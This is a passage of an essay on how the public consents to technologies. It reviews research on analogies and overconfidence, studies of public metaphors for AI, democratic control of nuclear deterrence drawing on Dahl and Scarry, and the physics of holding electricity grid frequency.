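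The evidence is thin, though. Only 15 of the 36 students entered this analysis, seven who had used a fluid throughout and eight who had used moving objects. The rest had switched between analogies or failed other checks. Gentner and Gentner reported the pattern as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 4.53 is slightly below the 4.67 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level with a sample of that size. The students had also chosen their own analogies, so those who already had some understanding of resistors may have been more likely to choose moving objects.

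The second experiment dealt with that problem by teaching the analogies. Eighteen students each read a one-page explanation. Seven read about a crowd of mice running through gates while a loudspeaker urged them on, six about water driven by a pump, and five about water from a reservoir. In the crowd group, 93 percent of the answers about the current with two resistors in parallel counted as right, compared with 63 percent in the water groups.

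That comparison overstates the crowd group's performance, because the scoring accepted both "equal to" and "greater than", and only "greater than" is correct. On another task, where only "greater than" counted, 71 percent of the crowd group answered correctly, compared with 50 percent of the pump group and 40 percent of the reservoir group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The crowd group had a clearer lead on a question about voltage, which 86 percent answered correctly, compared with 42 and 50 percent in the other two groups.

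Gentner and Gentner had also predicted that the reservoir group would do best with batteries in parallel, but only 40 percent of its answers were right, compared with 64 percent in the crowd group. This turned out to be because the reservoir group misunderstood water. Its students got only 35 percent right when they answered the same kind of question about reservoirs. Later interviews suggested that even college-educated people imagine water rushing out of its source and gradually weakening along the pipe, when the flow through a single pipe is the same all the way along. The people interviewed made the same mistake about electric current.

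People can be familiar with the base of an analogy without understanding it. Nearly everyone uses taps, but few people could say what happens to the pressure when a town builds a second water tower next to the first. A campaigner who compares a technology to something familiar may be passing on a mistaken idea of how the familiar thing works.

Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated, which is a serious gap because they had only 15 and 18 participants. Some later work is consistent with their results. *Analogy for Drudes free electron model to promote students understanding* describes an encouraging pilot of another circuit analogy in three Portuguese classes. *Learning physics in context* describes university students who kept making small mistakes about circuits but got the right answers when they thought in terms of Gentner and Gentner's analogies. It seems safe to say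 that analogies can shape what people infer, but a pilot and a classroom anecdote can't settle how large the effect is.

People also rarely come up with the best analogy unaided. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* reports experiments in which people failed to think of a helpful comparison that they demonstrably had in memory. Surface similarities reminded them of other cases more often than shared structure did, although researchers later disputed both findings. If the findings are even partly right, whoever supplies the public's analogy has considerable influence over which questions people get right.

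### Feeling informed

An analogy may also make people feel that they understand more than they do. Psychologists call a general form of this problem the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave themselves lower ratings than before. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

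The basic effect has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data, so that they can't adjust the analysis to suit the results.)

The meaning of the effect is less certain. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that people judged their own understanding more accurately when they were told to think about a thing's physical parts and processes instead of what it does. Some of the apparent illusion may therefore come from misunderstanding the question. Someone who says they know how a phone works may mean that they can use one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* also discusses this confusion. In the experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried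 to explain one thing, such as a zipper, then claimed to know less about something unrelated, such as how snow forms. Explaining may make people more modest in general without showing them what in particular they don't understand.

For public decisions, confusing use with understanding matters more than the label. People can correctly believe they know how to use electricity and still have no idea what they would be permitting if they approved a new power line.

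In *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley tested whether analogies add to false confidence. In their first experiment, 61 students read 37 short statements from a geology textbook. Half the students saw versions with an analogy, for instance that magma rises through denser rock the way oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing. On a scale from 1 to 5, these students rated their likely understanding at 3.45 on average, while the others rated theirs at 2.96. None of the 37 statements got a lower average rating with its analogy than without it.

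The second experiment put the same sentences into passages of about a thousand words, which 54 other students read before taking a test. This time the analogies did not change the students' confidence or their overall test scores, though on two of the six topics the students who had read the analogies seem to have done somewhat worse. Both groups overestimated their scores by about one question out of five.

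A politician's comparison in a television advertisement is much closer to the single sentences than to the long passages, because it is short and viewers are not tested on it afterwards. Nobody has shown that the geology results apply to politics, but if they do, a slogan would be the kind of analogy most likely to produce confidence without knowledge.

Analogies may improve understanding more when they explain the comparison. Griffin and colleagues cite a count of 874 analogies in introductory geology materials, 81 percent of which did not explain how parts of the familiar thing matched parts of the thing being taught. In a later project, *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues gave some students analogies with fuller explanations. The plain version of one analogy compared a spreading continental glacier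 to honey on a plate. The fuller version explained that honey is too weak to stand up in a column and so flows outward from where it lands. Students who got these explanations together with images understood the geology better and judged their own understanding more accurately. Plain analogies again raised confidence without improving understanding.

### Whether admitting ignorance changes minds

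If overconfidence sustains strong opinions, asking people to explain a policy might make them more moderate. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reported this effect. The researchers asked 198 Americans about policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After writing out how two of the policies worked, participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 who rated their support both before and after, the average distance from a neutral position shrank from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a possible 3. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their view did not become more moderate in this way; only explaining how a policy produces its results seemed to have the effect.

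Later studies have not reproduced the finding that asking people to explain a policy moderates their opinions. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. People again felt that they understood less after trying to explain, but their opinions were as extreme as before. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) did not reproduce the moderation either. An online catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists both attempts as failures and records no successes.

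The replications used much larger samples than the original research, so the safest conclusion is that people can discover their own ignorance and keep their opinions. That may be reasonable, since people's reasons for a view, like those of Mendocino's organic farmers, may not depend on the science. But when a vote rests on a misunderstanding, a government can't rely on voters to change their minds just because they realize how little they know, so someone has to correct the misunderstanding.

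### Tool, brain or thief

People use an unusual number of analogies for AI. Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI. Each describes what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser) or its side effects (a pollutant).

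Maas argued that analogies influence policy at every stage, from which inventions attract money to how judges apply old laws. For example, a legislature that thinks of AI as a product will turn to product safety law, which deals poorly with risks that arise during development. Artists suing the makers of image generators for copyright infringement described the software as a collage tool that stores compressed copies of their pictures. Critics instead compared it to an art inspector who measures pictures without keeping them. Under the collage analogy the companies have copied the artists' work, while under the inspector analogy they may have done nothing unlawful.

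The conclusions people draw from an analogy are often true or false, even though the analogy as a whole may be neither. Maas was therefore too generous in holding that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. Someone who thinks that two resistors in parallel reduce the current is wrong, whatever their purpose. Whether an image generator stores compressed copies of its training pictures is also a question of fact, and the artists' analogy depended on the answer.

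The public has its own analogies too. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They sorted the answers into 20 groups, of which tools and brains were the most common at 10 percent each, followed by search engines at 9 percent and assistants at 8 percent. Only 57 people, or 0.5 percent, called AI a thief. Over the period, comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The researchers also used automated scoring to track what the metaphors implied about AI. By this measure, the share that treated AI as human-like rose by 34 percent, average warmth rose by 41 percent, and implied competence fell by 8 percent.

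The participants gave these answers when AI was much weaker, and they had no chance to explain what they inferred from their analogies. A person who writes that AI is like a brain may mean that it reasons, that it stores memories or that nobody understands it. One participant compared AI to a child that was "happy to provide output", which conveys affection more than a belief about how the system works.

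In a survey, people who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. *Metaphors for AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, took this as evidence that metaphors can be used to manipulate trust. But the survey recorded metaphors and trust at the same time, so people may have called AI a thief because they already distrusted it. In that case, changing the metaphor might not change their trust.

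### What a change of words does

Experiments can separate these possibilities. In a well-known 2011 experiment, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described crime in a city as either a beast or a virus. Participants who read about a beast leaned more towards policing and punishment, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to measures resembling public health. Maas pointed out, however, that most people in both groups favoured law and order, though the majority was smaller in the virus group.

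For AI, the effect of wording seems smaller still. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 815 Americans who had read several pages about AI. The main part of the experiment used neutral explanatory articles about either language models or systems that recommend films and products. The researchers edited each article into two versions with the same content. In one they wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

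The human-like wording made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the data favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the last. Even the ranking of who deserves blame (the user, the developer or the AI itself) stayed about the same. Making Science Public describes a common worry, in the case of radiology, that words like "assistant" shift responsibility away from the doctor. Hou and colleagues' results count against this worry but don't rule it out, because the study covered a single sitting and people hear such words for years.

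A further 97 participants read openly alarming articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on who was responsible for harms and on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed, and the results on losing control were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues concluded that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

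That seems right, but one of the alarming articles also used an analogy, warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The experiment can't show whether readers responded to the analogy or to the claims around it. It also had no matching group that read a calm text on the same risks.

The results fit with Gentner and Gentner's, although they may seem to conflict. Readers don't need to infer anything in particular from a verb such as "think", and nobody could use it to work out whether AI is good for society. The students solving circuit problems, however, had to work something out, and the analogy gave them a way to do it. So campaigners and regulators probably worry too much about single words. The comparisons that deserve scrutiny are those people use to draw conclusions that bear on their decisions.

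### When an analogy is good enough

Checking an analogy for a public decision takes four steps:

1. State the conclusion that people are drawing from it and that their decision depends on.
2. Ask whether the conclusion is true of the base.
3. Find out whether it is true of the target, from someone who knows the target or from a trial.
4. Look for another reasonable analogy that leads to the opposite conclusion.

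If the conclusion fails the second or third step, the analogy is misleading for that decision, even if it works well for others. If a rival analogy supports the opposite conclusion, neither can settle the matter, so people need evidence about the technology itself.

The extension cord analogy was accurate enough for the complaint that the power would cross Maine on its way to somebody else, but it was misleading for a Massachusetts household wondering whether the power would always come, as the January cold showed. The household could just as well have compared Québec to a neighbour who sells spare firewood but keeps it during a cold spell. Since the two analogies imply different answers to its question, the household would have had to ask what the contract required and how much power Québec needed for itself in winter.

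Analogies can support decisions that depend on a simple relation, if someone has checked that the relation also holds for the technology. People can learn from an analogy what kind of thing they would be permitting, who would depend on whom and what sort of failure to fear. Analogies also help people find questions to ask. They cannot support a decision that depends on amounts, such as whether a benefit is worth a one-in-a-thousand risk, because amounts do not carry over from the familiar case to the technology. They also cannot settle a choice between two technical designs that fit the same analogy equally well.

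The third step requires someone who can do the checking, which is easier for some technologies than for others. Anyone with a meter can test the claim about resistors, but testing an analogy for nuclear deterrence would require a trial that nobody can safely run. For AI-run systems, there may be no human who can check, but some of the conclusions that matter to the public are not about how these systems work.

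Suppose a city proposes to let AI run its water supply and describes the system as an autopilot. Residents may conclude that trained people could take over if something went wrong, as pilots can. They can check this without understanding the AI by asking whether the city still employs people who know how to run the pumps, and whether those people have recently done it for a day with the AI switched off. If the city has let them all go, the system is more like a contractor who has replaced the staff and holds the only keys, and the autopilot analogy is misleading because nobody could take over.

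An official voter guide could give every voter these checks. Maine's could have let each side explain where the other's preferred analogy fails, and asked engineers to confirm the factual claims. This would add a few lines per analogy. The geology experiments suggest that explaining how an analogy works, ideally with a picture, helps people more than the analogy alone.

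## Delegation: nuclear deterrence

Most citizens of nuclear-armed democracies leave deterrence to officials. That can be a respectable kind of consent, since people can sensibly delegate a task they could not do themselves, as long as those who take it on stay answerable to them. With nuclear weapons, it is doubtful that they do, because the person in charge may have only minutes to decide, and a nuclear war may leave nobody alive to hold that person to account.

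### How the threat is meant to work

No country has a reliable defence against a large missile attack, so a government that fears such an attack tries to deter it by threatening to strike back so hard that the attacker would lose more than it could gain. For this threat to work, enough of the government's weapons must survive the attack, somebody must survive to order their use, and the enemy must believe that the order would be given.

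Submarines largely solve the problem of keeping nuclear weapons safe from a first strike. An enemy cannot reliably find them, and they could fire days, weeks or even months after an attack. The people who give the orders are harder to protect, since one strike on the capital could kill every official entitled to order a reply. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less from a submarine offshore, so a government that wants to decide before the missiles land has no time to assemble a parliament. This is the main argument for letting the American president order a launch alone. In other nuclear-armed states, too, one person usually decides, with a few others to verify or authorize the order.

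Engineering cannot make an enemy believe a threat to retaliate. Destroying the enemy's cities would not bring back a country's own. A large country might save some of its people by hitting weapons the enemy had not yet fired, but for a small one retaliation would be little more than revenge. Leaders have to convince an enemy that they would do something they may have no good reason to do, so they must sound the same whether or not they are bluffing.

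Theorists disagree about how convincing nuclear threats need to be. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat can deter even when nobody is sure it will be carried out. On a view called existential deterrence, the weapons deter just by existing. The historical record cannot settle this disagreement, because deterrence succeeds when attacks do not happen.

A force ready to fire within minutes may fire by mistake. In November 1979 a training programme made screens at the American warning centre show a mass Soviet attack. Van Buuren notes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that false alarms have nearly triggered nuclear war many times.

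### Scorpions, drivers and umbrellas

In July 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. Either could kill the other, but only by risking its own life.

In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) would have preferred to give readers numbers, but the law on secrets obliged him to "tell about it without communicating anything". His rough guess was that the Soviet Union was four years behind, and he warned that the lead would soon mean little because America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not offset the Soviets' two-thousandth. He wanted the government to publish roughly how many weapons it had and what they would do, most of which he thought the enemy already knew. Until then, he wrote, "public opinion cannot exist in this field". A senior air defence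 officer had recently said that the policy was to protect the striking force and not really the country, and Oppenheimer blamed such follies on facts being too secret for anyone to discuss.

Oppenheimer's analogy of two scorpions in a bottle shows that each side's safety depends on the other's restraint. Like any analogy, it does not convey the quantities involved, which Oppenheimer thought the public most needed to know. It also leaves out bystanders, bluffing and false alarms, such as a training programme mistaken for an attack. A person who reasons from it will therefore expect war to come from hostility and overlook how it might come from error.

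The game of chicken, which Bertrand Russell applied to nuclear policy in 1959, includes the bluffing involved in deterrence. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by seeming reckless, and so has reason to hide a plan to swerve. But both drivers know they are playing and can see the road, so the game has no equivalent of a false alarm, in which a driver would react to headlights that aren't there. The drivers also chose to risk their own lives, whereas a president risks the lives of a whole population.

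Governments prefer to say that several American allies live "under the nuclear umbrella", which means that the United States has promised to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Citizens of these countries can correctly infer from the phrase that they depend on whoever controls the weapons, but they would be wrong to infer that anything shields them. A nuclear arsenal stops no missiles and works only if the enemy decides not to launch them. The analogy also leaves out the possibility that an enemy will treat the American promise as a bluff and test it. Nor does it convey that living under this protection may make a country a target, or that nuclear weapons could start a war by accident.

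### Dahl on delegating and giving away

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote about how atomic weapons were affecting democracy in the same year as Oppenheimer. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) reprints parts of his essay, "Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process". Dahl thought it hardly debatable that democratic processes worked badly for atomic policy. He argued that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that affected more lives than any old-fashioned autocrat's had. Even without secrecy, the choices seemed to "defy wide popular understanding and control". He allowed that a healthy democracy might still be adjusting to something new.

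Dahl stated the problem more exactly in his short book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy* quotes its central passage. Dahl wrote that a democracy can leave complex decisions to experts. But if most people know too little even to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate, they have "alienated" their authority, or given it away, rather than delegated it. The more they do this, the more the outward forms of democracy "clothe a de facto regime of guardianship".

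Guardianship is rule by those thought to know best, who are not answerable to the ruled. Plato gave the idea its best-known form, and Dahl also found it in Confucius and in Lenin's theory of the party. He gave his case against it in a lecture in Chile, adapted from the book. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, pointed out that nuclear policy depends on at least five moral questions:

1. Can a nuclear war ever be justified?
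2. Is it permissible to threaten one in order to prevent one?
3. In what circumstances, if any, may a government use the weapons?
4. What may it aim them at?
5. When would it be better to surrender?

Knowing how a warhead works does not help answer the moral questions that deterrence raises. Dahl drew on a 1983 pastoral letter in which the American Catholic bishops condemned any first use of nuclear weapons and any retaliation against cities. The bishops nevertheless gave deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance", a phrase quoted in Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*. Their position is awkward because it permits a threat while forbidding much of what would carry it out, but expertise in physics could not have shown them where they had gone wrong. Dahl saw no reason to think that nuclear planners had better moral judgement than other people, and suspected that their work might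 dull it.

He also doubted that expertise helps much with the risks. One strategy might offer a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely but kill almost every American if it failed. Another might make war much more likely but kill about a quarter of Americans if war came. An expert may be able to improve these estimates, but the choice also depends on one's attitude to risk, and nobody is an expert in which attitude is right.

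Experts can be as inconsistent about risk as anyone else. Dahl described an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first, but when the psychologists reworded the same options, most chose the second. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

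The planners had made practical mistakes as well. They had put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder. In 1982 the North American warning centre still had no reliable emergency power supply. The official who had looked after the "football", the case that holds the president's launch codes, wrote that no new president in his time had received more than one briefing on its contents, and the presidents did not know the combination.

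Dahl's last argument was that guardians might know what was best but lack the virtue to pursue it. No authoritarian government, he argued, had found a satisfactory way to choose guardians, train them or remove the bad ones. The people can take back authority they have delegated, but under guardianship, he said, their only recourse is revolution.

### The guardians' reply

A defender of guardianship can accept most of this. Dahl foresaw the reply that missile planners are not what Plato had in mind, and that a society could educate people in both strategy and ethics before trusting them with power. The philosopher David Estlund states the reasoning behind this reply: if some people know what a community ought to do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to see that it is done. Dahl could hardly respond that there is nothing of this kind to know, since he thought every civilized person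 recognized that killing innocent people indiscriminately is wrong.

Dahl's remaining arguments were that the people know as much about morality as any elite, that an elite would not act on its knowledge unless the people controlled it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three in *The democracy and substantive justice* and concludes that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of.

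This weakens the argument from expert error. Voters are also swayed by how a problem is worded, and they know much less than experts about missiles. If neither group has better moral judgement, even a slightly better knowledge of the facts ought to count in the experts' favour. The experts' defenders could add that the present arrangement has avoided nuclear war for decades, though the false alarms suggest that some of this was luck.

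The reply is weaker on removal. A country might find wise guardians, but it would need some way to dismiss any who turned out to be foolish, and it might discover their foolishness only through a nuclear war that destroyed it. Dahl's case requires voters to be able to remove the people in charge, not to be better judges than experts, so it depends on whether voters can still do that when the decision is about nuclear war.

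### Having the weapons and using them

Van Buuren argues only that the people cannot control foreign policy on nuclear deterrence, and makes no moral demands on that policy. The argument accepts, for the sake of argument, that deterrence prevents some attacks and that this benefit outweighs the risk of accidents.

Citizens might exercise power over a policy in three ways. In the representative mode, they elect and remove those who decide. In the pluralist mode, parties, unions and campaign groups put pressure on the government between elections. In the participatory mode, citizens take part themselves, for instance in a referendum. A policy is democratic if at least one of these modes gives people real power over it.

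Legislatures vote for the money that maintains nuclear arsenals. Van Buuren accepts this as consent to having the weapons, but it is not consent to any particular use. Voters do not approve each police operation either, and one could argue that delegation always leaves such particulars open. But voters can protest while an operation is going on and punish the government afterwards. Van Buuren then asks whether anything similar is possible with a nuclear strike.

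Some of the obstacles come from the strategies governments have chosen. One person decides because the decision may be urgent, but only retaliation might be. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike after a Soviet attack on Europe, which is enough time to consult a discreet group of legislators or judges. Retaliation can wait too, and India plans to delay it. Governments that insist on a rapid reply want an elected leader to give the order before being killed, but this leaves no time to consult anyone else.

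The alternative is to authorize someone in advance. British prime ministers write secret letters for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. France appears to have arranged for power to pass to an unelected official whose identity is secret. The secrecy protects this official from the enemy, but also from scrutiny by voters.

Bluffing causes a different problem. Suppose most voters want to keep the weapons as a threat but never use them. A candidate who promised that would weaken the threat, so a candidate who agrees with these voters has to talk like one who would launch. Voters can't tell the two kinds of candidate apart, so a vote for either can't count as permission for a strike.

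Secrecy about costs, accidents and plans makes it hard to judge leaders afterwards. American nuclear documents stay classified for an average of 57 years.

A government could reduce all these obstacles by accepting a less certain deterrent, but others come from the weapons themselves. A conventional war needs soldiers and factory workers, who can refuse to take part, but a nuclear strike needs only a few people and is over in minutes. If the enemy also has nuclear weapons, its retaliation may destroy the voters, courts and parliament that would have held the leader to account. Van Buuren observes elsewhere that the 1.4 billion people of democratic India would then have no more representatives than their neighbours in Pakistan.

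Finally, nuclear weapons threaten people who have no vote in the countries that own them, including people in allied countries. In the 1980s the United States secretly replaced its nuclear weapons in the Netherlands despite the largest protests in Dutch history, and Dutch voters could not vote out an American president.

| Obstacle to popular control | Source | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
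| One person decides | Strategy | Delaying retaliation; consulting others before a first strike |
| Voters can't tell a bluff from an intention | Strategy | Relying on the mere existence of the weapons |
| Costs, accidents and plans stay secret | Strategy | Keeping only technical details secret |
| Nobody can stop a strike once it begins | Speed, and the few people needed | Only disarmament |
| No institutions may survive to hold leaders to account | Destructiveness | Only disarmament |
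| Foreigners have no vote | Global reach | Only disarmament or a world government |

The point about foreigners may apply too widely. Carbon emissions also harm people who have no vote where the emissions occur, yet few would conclude that no country can have a democratic energy policy. The point about destruction is more serious, because destruction would remove the accountability that separates delegating power from giving it away. But it doesn't apply to every case, since a strike on a country without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies could leave the attacker's elections and courts intact.

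### The constitutional objection

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry draws a legal conclusion from the same facts in *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014). Scarry calls nuclear weapons "out of ratio" weapons because a very small number of people can use them to kill a very large number. Scarry argues that a president who can launch them alone bypasses two parts of the US Constitution. One gives Congress the power to declare war, so that hundreds of representatives have to agree to it. The other is the Second Amendment, which on Scarry's reading spreads the nation's arms across its population, so that a government cannot fight unless many people are willing to.

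The constitutional text may not be clear enough to support this. Henkin, in *United States Nuclear Defense Policy*, wrote that its sparse provisions left the division of authority over basic military policy undecided even in the days of primitive weapons. Others defend the president's authority on practical grounds. Texas National Security Review's *Should presidential command over nuclear launch have limitations* argues that one person can act faster than the 535 members of Congress, and with less risk of leaks. That argument is persuasive for retaliation, but much less so for a first strike that the government has days to consider. Starting a war without Congress is also hardest to reconcile with the Constitution in that case. A compromise would require a second member of the executive branch to agree to any first use, but this would not involve the public's representatives in Congress.

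Scarry's argument also applies only to US law, which Americans could amend. If they voted to give the president the power to launch nuclear weapons openly, the constitutional objection would disappear, but it would still be unclear whether they could meaningfully agree to an arrangement that depends on keeping them ignorant.

### Agreeing not to know

Citizens could arguably consent to being deceived by their government. Someone who asks a mechanic to repair an engine has tacitly allowed the mechanic to open the bonnet. Similarly, the political philosopher Glen Newey argued that citizens who authorize a goal that the government can reach only by lying to them have also authorized the lie. On this view, such a lie respects their will, and a people that entrusts its security to others is still governing itself, just as someone who chooses to follow a friend's advice is still making their own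 decisions.

In a careful version of the argument, deception is justified only if it substantially advances an important goal and is vital to achieving it. Citizens must also not have made clear that they oppose what the government is doing, and the action must not be wrong in itself. Hiding the positions of submarines easily meets these conditions, but hiding past accidents does not, because officials who do so are mostly protecting themselves from voters, and the enemy would gain little from learning about the accidents.

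The bluff is a harder case. Van Buuren objects that a government would weaken its threat by admitting it may be lying about its willingness to launch. But enemies already know that leaders might be bluffing. If Schelling is right that uncertain threats can deter, a public could openly approve a policy of never saying when its government would use the weapons. People would then be consenting to their own ignorance on that one subject, which involves no contradiction.

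Delegating decisions about nuclear weapons may still be unwise. Patients' waivers of their right to information are easiest to defend when they can later be revoked, but nobody can reverse a nuclear launch. Citizens also can't object to a secret policy until somebody leaks it. And delegation lets them enjoy whatever safety the nuclear threat provides without feeling responsible for the harm threatened.

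### When publics were asked

American voters came closest to a direct say on nuclear weapons in 1982. Campaigners proposed a "freeze", in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons in a way that each could verify. About three-quarters of voters in Wisconsin supported it in September. In November it won in eight of the nine states that voted on it, with just 52 percent in California, and lost only in Arizona.

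The votes on the freeze were only advisory, unlike the binding votes that a few countries have held on nuclear power stations. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for it in 1983, but the Senate did not, and neither superpower froze its arsenal. Falk (2019) argues that the decline of representative democracy in the United States prevents voters from turning their mandate for less nuclear risk into policy. The freeze seems to fit this description, but voters in 49 states chose Reagan again in 1984. They may have changed their minds about the freeze, or cared more about the economy. Because a presidential election covers many issues at once, the result doesn't show what they wanted done about warheads.

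The freeze votes concerned how many weapons to have. The main evidence on opinions about using them comes from survey experiments, in which researchers vary the details of an imaginary crisis. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino had Americans read a mock news story about a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb in Syria. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely as a conventional one to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when it was twice as likely.

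Sagan and Valentino posed a much harder moral choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents imagined a war in which invading Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers, while a nuclear strike on an Iranian city might end the fighting at once. Around 60 percent said they would approve of the strike if it killed 100,000 civilians, and about as many approved if it killed 2 million.

Such answers can change with what people know. Koch and Wells, in *Still Taboo?* (2021), found less support for a nuclear strike among people who had read vivid details of what a strike does to its victims. The experiments also give respondents odds of success and death tolls that are more certain than any president's estimates would be, and respondents know that nobody will act on their answers. Their answers are evidence of what a public might permit, but they don't count as its consent.

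They do cast doubt on the common assumption that giving the public more control over nuclear weapons would make their use less likely. Scarry and Dahl both hoped that wider participation would bring more restraint or more responsibility. It might, but the case for asking the public can't depend on the public giving the answer that critics of the weapons want. Van Buuren, by contrast, cites surveys showing very little public support for nuclear weapons in allied countries, even though their governments continue to rely on them.

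### How much of this is delegation

The decision to own nuclear weapons comes closest to delegation. Voters elect the representatives who fund the weapons and could elect others, and the freeze campaign at least forced Congress to debate the matter. But the delegation is poor while governments conceal accidents and costs, because voters can't judge how their representatives have used their authority.

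Dahl's word "alienated" describes the authority to launch nuclear weapons better than "delegation" or "guardianship" does, because the public has given the power away, though to a person it chose. Presidents are not guardians in Plato's sense, since nobody chooses them for their knowledge of strategy and voters can dismiss them at the next election. Their authority to launch is not delegated either, since there might not be a next election after a war with another nuclear power, and so the public has no assurance that anyone would answer for the decision.

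The officials who write the war plans look more like guardians. They are unelected and chosen for their expertise, and most of their judgements are hidden from the people whose lives depend on them. A president with ten minutes to choose among their options is unlikely to devise a better one. Nobody has asked people in countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally to grant any authority, and they have had no opportunity to refuse it.

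Governments could restore some delegation by requiring elected legislators to agree before any first strike, and by disclosing accidents and costs within a few years instead of after half a century. Voters could use either reform without understanding how a warhead works, but neither would help them once a launch had begun.

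## Acceptance through use: the electricity grid

Almost everyone uses the electricity grid, but people who switch on a kettle knowingly agree to very little, because they know little about what grid operators do. If using a technology counted as permitting it, the grid would have stronger public consent than any law or government.

### Holding the frequency

Grids store little electricity, so power stations must produce it at the moment customers use it. Operators forecast demand, schedule enough plants to meet it and keep others in reserve. They judge the balance between supply and demand from second to second by the grid's frequency. The current changes direction in step with the spinning generators, completing 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 in the United States. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

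Inertia is the tendency of the grid's heavy generators to keep spinning. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) explains that if a large plant fails, the energy stored in the remaining generators makes up for the lost power for a few seconds. This gives other plants time to detect the falling frequency and raise their output automatically. In most of the United States, some customers lose their supply if the frequency falls below 59.5 Hz, less than 1 percent under the normal 60 Hz. A similar tolerance for a driver travelling at 60 miles an hour would be half a mile an hour.

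A short formula gives the speed of the fall just after a failure:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here df/dt is the rate at which the frequency f falls, in hertz per second, and f0 is the normal frequency. ΔP is the power lost, and S is the combined capacity of the generators. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full capacity.

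Suppose a 50 Hz system has a capacity of 30 gigawatts (GW) and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, so that its spinning machines store 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy. If the system loses 1.5 GW of supply, the machines lose 1.5 gigawatt-seconds every second, or 1.25 percent of their stored energy. Because a spinning object's energy depends on the square of its speed, the machines slow by only about half that percentage, and the frequency falls with them at about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 49 Hz, where European grids start to disconnect customers, in just over three seconds. With half the inertia, it would take half as long.

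Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and do not add inertia unless engineers design them to. Denholm and colleagues point out that the same electronics can respond to a falling frequency much faster than a steam valve, which reduces the inertia a grid needs.

### Holding the voltage

Operators also have to keep the voltage within limits, which is a more local job than controlling frequency. *The physics of power systems operation* (2015) explains that a power system has the same frequency everywhere, whereas voltage can be too high in one region and normal in the next.

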